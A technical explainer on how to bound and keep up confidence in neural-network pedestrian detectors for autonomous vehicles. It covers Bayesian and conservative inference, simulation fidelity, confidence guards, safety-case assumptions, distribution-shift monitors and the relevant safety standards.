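With a neutral starting assumption, the expected detection rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty. With no data, the uncertainty is 1 and the expected rate is 50%. This formula gives the same expected rate as a standard Bayesian update that starts by treating every detection rate as equally likely.

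The vehicle may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it estimates an 80% probability that it is raining and fails to detect a pedestrian, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a miss to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count. To get an overall estimate, CUBICS weights each situation by how often the vehicle is likely to be in it.

Herd and colleagues tested CUBICS on YOLOv12, a recent version of the YOLO detector, with 10,000 labelled images from the BDD100K driving dataset. For the person class, some of the results were:

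| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled rate is almost the same as the rate on clear days, so it does not show the problem in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate estimates into an overall one, the expected rate was still 65.3%. But the uncertainty was 21 times as large as in the pooled estimate, because the combined estimate includes uncertainty about how often each situation occurs and about situations with little data.

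They treat the foggy result mainly as a reason to collect more data or restrict where the vehicle drives. But even 22 people are enough to show a problem. If the cases were independent, a detector with a true detection rate of 65% would find five or fewer of the 22 people less than once in 10,000 attempts. The cases may not be independent, since several people may have been in the same foggy image.

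Small counts are also easy to distort. Suppose faulty weather labels add 20 people from clear days to the foggy group, and the detector found 13 of them. The expected detection rate in fog would rise from 25% to 43%. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved cases between groups and found the same kind of effect.

The test shows that separate estimates are more informative than a pooled one, but it used an existing labelled dataset, not shadow-mode data. The only simulated deployment ran for 5,000 cycles with known failure rates, and CUBICS recovered those rates. Labelling and finding rare cases therefore remain as difficult as before. The number of situations also grows quickly as factors are added, and ten yes-or-no factors already give 1,024.

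CUBICS never discounts old evidence, which is its main weakness for monthly retraining. Suppose the January network finds 9,000 of 10,000 pedestrians and the February network finds 700 of its first 1,000. The combined detection rate is about 88%, but the network in use finds only 70%. The engineers would have to restart the counts after each update or justify keeping some of the old ones.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

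Bayesian inference can combine test results with what engineers already had reason to believe. It normally requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend one in that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs and uses the least favourable prior that agrees with them.

Suppose the engineers' only belief before testing is that there is a 90% chance that the miss rate is at most 1 in 100,000. They want to claim a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the 90% sits exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad network is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n pedestrians without a miss, the probability that the claim is true is at least:

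0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.9999ⁿ)

With a prior belief of 90% in the claim, belief reaches 95% after about 8,300 pedestrians, compared with 29,956 under the zero-failure formula. The 95% here is a degree of belief in the claim, whereas in the zero-failure formula it is how often the test would catch a bad network. With a prior belief of 50%, the method needs about 32,700 pedestrians, and with 10% it needs about 57,100. The method therefore saves testing only if the engineers have good reasons for confidence before they start.

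The previous version's record could be one such reason. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) studies a Version B that engineers believe is no worse than Version A. If they are certain of this, every mile that A has driven without a fatality counts as a mile for B. If they are 99% confident, A's record alone can be enough within a certain range of miles. At 80%, B still needs a great deal of testing even after A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, because a longer record for A doesn't remove the 20% chance that B is worse.

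Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving with unchanged software. In their example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, a difference they use to support 90% confidence that summer driving is no worse. At that confidence, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. They leave software changes to future work.

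Evidence is harder to reuse after a model is retrained. Bloomfield and colleagues say evidence for a reliability claim must come from the same version of the software. They think data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component will probably be unusable, because engineers don't understand how the models work well enough to connect one version's record to the next. A retrained network that is more accurate on average may still be worse in some situations, since updates often introduce new errors.

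The old network's record could reasonably count as evidence for the new one if the engineers can show that the two networks nearly always give the same answer. The new network's miss rate can't exceed the old one's plus the rate at which they disagree. If each rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the new miss rate is below 2 in 10,000 with at least 90% confidence. To measure disagreement, the engineers need about 30,000 independent cases from current operation, but they don't need labels. This might work when the manufacturer compresses a network for a cheaper chip. It is unlikely to work after full retraining, because even two copies of the same design can disagree on several percent of images.

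### What simulation can add

A simulator can quickly produce 30,000 pedestrians on wet nights and record where each one is. Bloomfield and colleagues note that engineers can also repeat a scene exactly, watch every part of the system and stage accidents without risk. They also describe more realistic tests, such as running the real vehicle computer on simulated input or driving on a test track. These give engineers less control but make it easier to notice effects that the simulator's designers left out.

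As with the wrappers tested in a driving simulator, the results apply to real streets only if the simulator is realistic in the ways that affect the network. If the simulator contains no umbrellas, a detector could find a million simulated pedestrians without a miss and still miss every real pedestrian whose umbrella hides their head. If 1 in 1,000 real pedestrians carries such an umbrella, the real miss rate would then be at least 1 in 1,000.

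To check how closely the simulator matches reality, the engineers could recreate real scenes in it and run the network on both versions. The errors should occur in the same scenes, not just at the same average rate. If the network misses 10% of pedestrians in both real and simulated rain, but misses different people in each, the simulation is a poor guide to what causes the misses. The confidence scores should also match, or a threshold chosen in the simulator will be wrong on the road.

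Checking the simulator's fidelity for rare failures has the original sample-size problem. To show that people with features missing from the simulator make up fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, the engineers need to examine about 30,000 real pedestrians. The check also applies to only one network at a time, because the February network may respond to a texture or reflection that did not affect the January network and that the simulator renders badly.

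Simulation is therefore most useful for finding failures. Engineers can investigate a single simulated collision and then look for the same failure in real recordings. Even a million simulated successes are much weaker evidence about how rarely the vehicle will fail.

### The model, the score and the guard

A low miss rate, a useful confidence score and an effective guard are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others:

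| Claim | What engineers measure | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely makes errors | Errors among labelled cases from operation | Measure again |
| The score is low when the model is wrong | Share of the model's errors with scores below the threshold | Measure again |
| The guard prevents harm | Whether the vehicle responds in time, and whether its response causes new dangers | Keep the braking tests if nothing else has changed, but check how often the guard is triggered |

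Testing the score requires examples of the model's errors, so a better model makes the score harder to validate. To show with 95% confidence that the score flags at least 90% of errors, the engineers need 29 errors, and the score must flag all of them. Collecting that many takes about 29,000 pedestrians if the model misses 1 in 1,000, and about 290,000 if it misses 1 in 10,000. The engineers could collect errors faster by searching for difficult images, but the score might flag those errors more or less often than ordinary ones.

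The three rates combine in a simple way. Suppose the model misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, the score flags 90% of those misses, and the vehicle slows in time in 95% of the flagged cases. The rate of misses without a timely response is:

0.001 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.000145

That is about 1.5 in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues describe how to work in the other direction with fault trees, which start from an accident and trace the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers can use the trees to divide a safety target for the whole vehicle into limits for each component.

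The braking figure is the easiest to support. Showing that the vehicle slows in time in at least 95% of cases takes 59 successful trials, which the engineers can stage on a test track by feeding the guard a low score. The results can carry over to the next update because the trials do not depend on which network produced the score. However, the engineers have to measure how early the low score arrives for each network, because the results depend on that timing.

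The guard may get a second chance if the network finds the pedestrian in a later frame. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt this helps much. On MOT16, a standard test of tracking people in video, one of the better trackers missed about 24% of individual appearances and lost almost 22% of people for most of their time in view. The misses seem to be concentrated on the same people.

Road logs help assess the guard only if they distinguish needless interventions from failures to intervene. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat a safety monitor as a classifier that either allows a planned action or intervenes. In their illustration, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. If the log recorded only "four failures", all four could be needless interventions,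 or all four could be failures to intervene. They find that even a cautious analysis of such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

An intervention also changes what happens next, so if the vehicle slows and nobody is hurt, the engineers don't know whether it needed to slow. Salako and Muhammad describe using data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, which may involve simulating how other road users would have reacted. The estimated number of needless interventions then depends partly on that simulation, so an assessor also needs evidence that the simulation is accurate.

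## How the assumptions are stated in a safety case

The claim "the guard detects unreliable predictions" is too vague for any test to refute. It would be true of a guard that caught one error in a thousand and of a guard that caught them all. Engineers can make it testable by adding six details:

| Detail | In the pedestrian example |
|---|---|
| Failure type | The network answers "clear road" when a pedestrian is 30 to 60 metres ahead |
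| Bound | The stability score is below the threshold of 0.93 for at least 90% of these missed pedestrians |
| Confidence level | 95%, based on a random sample of missed pedestrians |
| Operating conditions | Dry town streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h |
| Sensor type | The front camera of the current production vehicle |
| Model version | The February network, as compressed for the vehicle's computer |

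The new claim can turn out to be false, so evidence can now count for or against it. It is also much narrower than the original, so cyclists, wet roads, the network's miss rate and the vehicle's braking all need separate claims.

### The argument beneath the claim

Bloomfield and colleagues build arguments from a small set of standard steps. Adding the six details is a concretion, which gives a vague claim a precise meaning. Three more steps connect the precise claim to the evidence:

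1. A substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent. The engineers replace all the pedestrians the network misses on the streets with a random sample of them.
2. A calculation produces a number. If the sample contains 29 missed pedestrians and the score flags all of them, that is just enough to support the 90% bound at 95% confidence.
3. Evidence incorporation attaches the factual material. Here that means the network's logged answers and scores, the labels, and a record of which network produced the log.

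Each step also needs a side claim, which explains why the step is valid. For the substitution, the side claim is that the sample represents the streets. For the calculation, it is that misses are independent and that the engineers chose the threshold before they saw the sample. For the count, it is that the labels are correct. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams for brevity, but they say that a real safety case must state and justify them. For a confidence method, the side claims contain most of the assumptions that an update can make false.

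A small labelling error can make the top claim false. Suppose the labellers overlooked four pedestrians whom the network also missed, and all four had high scores. The score would then have flagged 29 of 33 misses, or 88%, but the test report would still show 29 of 29.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest looking for weaknesses like this by writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. A counter-case for the guard might be that the score stays high for people in dark coats because the network has learned to ignore them. The engineers could then test the score on pedestrians in dark coats whom the network missed. If the score fails that test, they have to change the guard or weaken the claim.

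### Assumptions about the model and its data

The pedestrian guard depends on at least six assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence | Defeater | Runtime check | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output format and meaning: a score from 0 to 1 for each class, in a fixed order | Correct outputs on stored images | An update returns 80 instead of 0.8, or swaps two classes | Reject impossible values and rerun some stored images at each start | Return to the previous network and its own threshold |
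| Repeatable behaviour: the same image gives the same output, or one that varies by a known amount | Repeated runs on the vehicle's computer | A random component is on in the vehicle but was off in the test | Process an occasional image twice | Slow down, then refit the threshold with the randomness included |
| Continuity, for attribution-based confidence: outputs change gradually with the input | Tests with gradually stronger alterations | A processing step makes the output jump | Compare the total attribution with the change in output | Stop treating the score as a lower bound |
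| Representative calibration data | A random sample across streets, hours and weather | The frames are from July and the vehicle is driving in December | Compare recent frames with the calibration frames | Slow down, then label new frames and recalibrate |
| Correct labels | A second person relabels a random sample | Labellers overlooked people in dark coats | No direct check, but the vehicle can save frames on which camera and lidar disagree | Correct the labels and count the errors again |
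| No shared cause of failure between guard and model | A count of how often both fail together | Low sun blinds the camera that both rely on | A separate light sensor | Slow down without waiting for a low score |

Attribution-based confidence is calculated from randomly altered copies of the input, so it varies between runs even if the network is repeatable. The test and the vehicle therefore need to use the same number of copies. Fixing the random numbers would make the test repeatable, but the result would still depend on which numbers the engineers chose.

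The continuity check uses the rule that attributions should add up to the difference between the outputs for the real image and the baseline. Suppose a processing step turns every pixel fully black or fully white, with the cutoff at a brightness of 0.5. As the algorithm fades in the image, the output jumps from 0 to 1, but the gradient is zero on both sides of the jump. The attributions then add up to 0 instead of 1, so the engineers can no longer justify calling the score conservative.

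### Which assumptions to check again

A change to the system or its surroundings reopens some of these assumptions and leaves others alone:

| Assumption | Camera replaced by lidar | Monthly retraining | Summer to winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output format and meaning | Reopen | Reopen, with a quick test | Keep |
| Repeatable behaviour | Reopen | Reopen, with a quick test | Keep |
| Continuity | Reopen | Reopen | Reopen for the new images |
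| Representative calibration data | Reopen | Keep, if nobody trained on the frames | Reopen |
| Correct labels | Reopen | Keep | Reopen for the new images |
| No shared cause of failure | Reopen | Reopen | Reopen |

After retraining, the engineers can do most of the checks by running the new network on stored images. In winter the network is the same, but people have to collect and label new frames. The last row needs another review every time because a new network can have new blind spots and a new season can bring new hazards, such as low sun.

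The top claim is about the February network, so keeping an assumption does not make the claim hold for the March network. The March network will miss different pedestrians, and the engineers need to measure again how many of those missed pedestrians the score flags. They could put the table in an advance change plan like those regulators accept for medical devices.

### Comparing new data with old

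The engineers can monitor whether the training data are still representative without labelling the operating inputs. The data monitor *SafeML* compares the empirical distribution functions of the two sets. For any value, such a function gives the share of examples at or below it. Suppose 20% of the training images have a brightness of 0.3 or less, compared with 70% of the latest images. The gap at 0.3 is 0.5. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap at any value. The Wasserstein distance is roughly the area between the two curves, so it also reflects how far the values have moved.

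The monitor has no labels, so it groups its buffered images by the network's predictions and makes the comparison one feature at a time. If the distance is small, the system accepts the predictions. If it is slightly too large, the system collects more images, and if it is far too large, a person or another fallback takes over.

*Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) uses power analysis to estimate how many examples the comparison needs for a good chance of detecting a real difference. For driving data from a simulator, the estimate was at most 91 examples, which the paper raises to 120. Collecting 120 examples takes four seconds at 30 frames per second. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres in that time, so this check is too slow for a pedestrian who steps into the road.

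Four seconds of driving also contain much less information than 120 separate scenes. If frames from those four seconds had a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for repeated frames would give an effective sample size of about two.

Farhad and colleagues set a threshold by starting with the distance between misclassified test examples and the training data, then raising it in small steps and counting true and false alarms. As they had expected, misclassified examples were further from the training data than correctly classified ones. For one classifier, the average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.083 for wrong answers and 0.019 for right ones. But the alarms were much less reliable in simulations of dangerous driving than of moderate driving. The test was also easy, because it compared batches in which every answer was wrong with batches in which 80% were right. It did not show whether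 the monitor would detect a batch with half its answers wrong.

In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues applied the method to German traffic signs with a buffer of 15 images. They added a significance test and ignored distances that could easily have arisen by chance. With a large training set, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance has to reach about 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level for 15 images, but only about 0.12 for 120 independent images. A small buffer can therefore miss a real change, and an insignificant distance is weak evidence that the images are familiar. Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not handle sudden changes well.

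Distances can also provide a continuous score. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023), Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues fitted a curve that converts the distance for a batch of 50 traffic signs into an estimated share of wrong answers. An uncertainty wrapper could use this number in its scope check. They fitted the curve on images with simulated fog and frost, then tested it on other images:

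| Simulated problems in the test, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | Batches rejected | Rejected wrongly | Poor batches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost, as in the fitting data | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Frost and snow | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Motion blur and defocus blur | 13 | 5 | 0 |

The monitor made more mistakes on problems it had not been fitted to, although the samples were small. A batch counted as poor only if more than half its answers were wrong, so rejecting one with 40% wrong answers counted as a mistake.

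In both papers, Farhad and colleagues used the network's last layer to calculate distances for traffic signs, because raw pixels are poor features for this purpose. This version of the method is not fully black-box. Retraining changes the last layer, so the engineers would have to recalculate the reference distributions and reset the thresholds after every update.

### Errors that a distance can miss

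A distance describes the inputs, and the network affects a pixel-based distance only by sorting the images into classes. The badly retrained detector described earlier found 10 of the 50 pedestrians in 1,000 frames, so 40 of its 990 "clear road" frames contain a pedestrian. Whatever feature the monitor uses, those 40 frames can change the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for the group by at most 40 ÷ 990, or about 0.04. A gap of 0.04 is significant only with about 1,100 independent frames, and the actual gap would probably be smaller.

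Comparing one feature at a time can also miss new combinations of features. Suppose half the training frames show dry nights and half show wet days. If the vehicle encounters equal numbers of wet nights and dry days, half its frames are still dark and half are still wet. The distances for darkness and wetness are therefore both zero, although neither combination appeared in the training data.

A large distance doesn't necessarily mean that the network's answers are wrong, because some models stay accurate in new conditions. Distances are therefore better evidence of whether the data are representative than of whether the answers are correct. Evidence of correctness still has to come from labelled examples.

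### Combining several monitors

A vehicle may have separate monitors for its data, network and sensors, and someone has to decide how to interpret their outputs together. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose working out when the failure of each assumption could cause harm. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. If it has detected an obstacle, the measured distance must be accurate and the detection must not be a false alarm. If it has detected nothing, the distance is irrelevant, but the vehicle must not have missed an obstacle.

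Leaving out irrelevant assumptions avoids unnecessary alarms, but the logic also needs checking. The formula in the paper swaps false alarms and overlooked obstacles, which contradicts the paper's own explanation. A monitor built from that formula would check for the wrong error.

The same group tested the idea in simulation in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021). They started with a mathematical proof that each system is safe as long as two assumptions hold. A separate monitor estimated the probability that each assumption held. The simplest way to combine the two probabilities is to multiply them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. A Bayesian combination instead uses recordings of both monitors together to learn how their outputs relate to the assumptions.

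They tried this on a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle whose fin sometimes got stuck. The AUROC for predicting whether the system would stay safe was:

| | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Combining the monitors helped in both cases, partly because the assumptions were closely tied to safety. When at least one assumption was false, the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time.

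The combined number can still be too high. Under the paper's independence conditions, if each monitor's output is within e of the true probability, a product of x guarantees only that both assumptions hold with a probability of at least:

(x − e)²

With e at 0.05, a combined confidence of 0.55 guarantees a probability of only 0.25. Ruchkin and colleagues penalised overconfidence more heavily during fitting to make the monitors more cautious. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the product's overconfidence but raised its average calibration error from 0.11 to 0.31. For the car, it barely helped because one monitor became more overconfident in its highest scores.

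Treating dependent assumptions as independent can also make the safety estimate too low or too high, depending on how the assumptions combine, although Ruchkin and colleagues regard independence as a conservative assumption unless violations share a cause. Suppose two assumptions each hold 80% of the time and always fail together. If safety needs both, multiplying their probabilities gives 64%, which is cautious because the true figure is 80%. If safety needs only one, as with redundant sensors, assuming independence gives 96%, although the true figure is still 80%.

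A guard and a network are like redundant sensors, since the vehicle is in danger only when both fail. If the network is right 99% of the time, the guard works 90% of the time, and their failures are independent, at least one works 99.9% of the time. If the guard fails whenever the network does, that figure falls to 99%, and there are ten times as many dangerous cases.

The method is harder to apply to the pedestrian detector because the proof has to start from assumptions. In the underwater example, the perception network was too complex to include in the proof, so Ruchkin and colleagues assumed that its errors stayed within a limit. A black-box confidence score could help monitor that assumption. But Ruchkin and colleagues fit each monitor on labelled examples, so the engineers would need to refit a score-based monitor after retraining the detector.

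### Updating assurance confidence in operation

Monitoring results can also change the safety case itself. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach safety performance indicators to individual claims. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, such as the share of objects missed in a frame. Their method uses subjective logic, the system of belief, disbelief and uncertainty behind CUBICS, but treats failures more severely. It has three steps:

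1. Count the successes and failures of the indicator in a short window of frames, and turn the counts into an opinion.
2. Add this evidence to the existing opinion about the claim, which reduces uncertainty.
3. If there were any failures, move some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of failure.

Take a claim supported by 98 successes and no failures, followed by a window of ten frames with two failures. The disbelief in the indicator is 2 ÷ (10 + 2), or about 0.17. If the third step moves that share of the belief, the results are:

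| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the window | 0.980 | 0 | 0.020 | 99% |
| After adding the evidence | 0.964 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 97% |
| After the penalty | 0.803 | 0.179 | 0.018 | 81% |

An ordinary Bayesian update would stop at the second row. The penalty has the same effect as changing about 18 past successes into failures, and returning the belief to 0.95 would take about 33 windows without a failure. Herd and Heinemann chose to depart from Bayesian updating because they want a safety violation to lower confidence immediately and good performance to restore it slowly.

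However, the result is no longer an estimate of the success rate, and it also depends on the length of the window. Ten failures in one window of 100 frames would move about 10% of the belief. The same failures spread evenly over ten windows of ten frames would move more than half of it, not counting any belief that the new successes add. A low value is a good reason to investigate, but the engineers should not use it as a probability in a risk calculation.

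Herd and Heinemann demonstrated the method on a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. Before the simulation, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7%. They added some uncertainty to the resulting opinion because the test data might have been unrepresentative or of poor quality. In the simulator, they counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed at least half the cones within range, and they used windows of ten frames.

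In one scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones partly hid them. Belief in the claim fell, then recovered slowly. In a scene without failures, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night scene left more uncertainty because it supplied little evidence. The rule behaved as intended in the demonstration, which didn't test whether the updated confidence predicts accidents or future errors.

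The indicator was also much weaker than the claim. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never trigger a failure, so confidence in the claimed 95.7% detection rate would keep rising. For the pedestrian guard, the indicator should measure the same quantity as the claim, the share of missed pedestrians with scores below the threshold. The simulator provided the position of every cone, but on a real street, people or another sensor would first have to find the missed pedestrians.

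The method also assumes that windows are independent, which consecutive seconds of driving are not. Herd and Heinemann leave this to future work. They suggest increasing uncertainty when evidence is old, and acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set time. That delay may be acceptable for a fleet manager deciding whether to withdraw a network, but the guard must respond to each doubtful frame immediately.

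### What the standards ask for

The performance indicators come from UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. According to Herd and Heinemann, the 2023 edition requires evidence for every claim and objective data behind that evidence. It links each indicator to a claim, and a measurement beyond the indicator's threshold means the claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues cite UL 4600 as an example of a standard that sets goals without prescribing exactly how to meet them. The manufacturer therefore has to choose and defend the thresholds.

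UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading indicators, which give early warning. Herd and Heinemann cite the number of low-confidence classifications as one example of a leading indicator. This number can be misleading after retraining. In the earlier conformal example, the February network with January's threshold triggered the guard less often even though coverage had fallen, so a manufacturer that tracked only low-confidence predictions would have seen an apparent improvement.

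The first edition of ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, appeared in 2011 and did not consider machine learning. Aslansefat and colleagues cite an analysis that found about 40% of the standard's software safety methods do not apply to machine-learning models. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in 2024, addresses this gap and covers assurance arguments, data and measures during operation. A manufacturer would still need its own evidence that a particular score and threshold work with a particular network.

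### Assumptions that nobody has tested

Writing down an assumption doesn't make it true. A long table of assumptions can make a safety case look stronger than it is, because a reviewer may take a row marked "correct labels" as a sign that someone has checked the labels. The table can also be incomplete, because people can't list problems they haven't thought of, such as umbrellas that hide people's heads.

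Ruchkin and colleagues partly address the problem of unforeseen hazards by proving that the system is safe whenever the stated assumptions hold. Their method doesn't need a complete list of hazards, because an unforeseen hazard can cause harm only by violating one of those assumptions. The pedestrian detector has no such proof, so its engineers can't rule out that a row is missing from their table.

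A written assumption can be tested and given an owner. If the safety case states that "the calibration frames represent the streets", a reviewer can ask for the sampling plan, and a monitor can trigger a response if the assumption no longer holds in December. If the assumption is never written down, the vehicle may keep using the threshold set in July all winter.

Listing an assumption supports the safety case only if someone tests it. Each row in the list should record the date of the last test, the network version and the result. If a row has no test, the engineers should narrow the claim or make the vehicle more cautious. For example, if they can't show that the guard and network fail separately at night, they could limit the claim to daylight and have the vehicle drive slowly after dark, whatever the confidence score.
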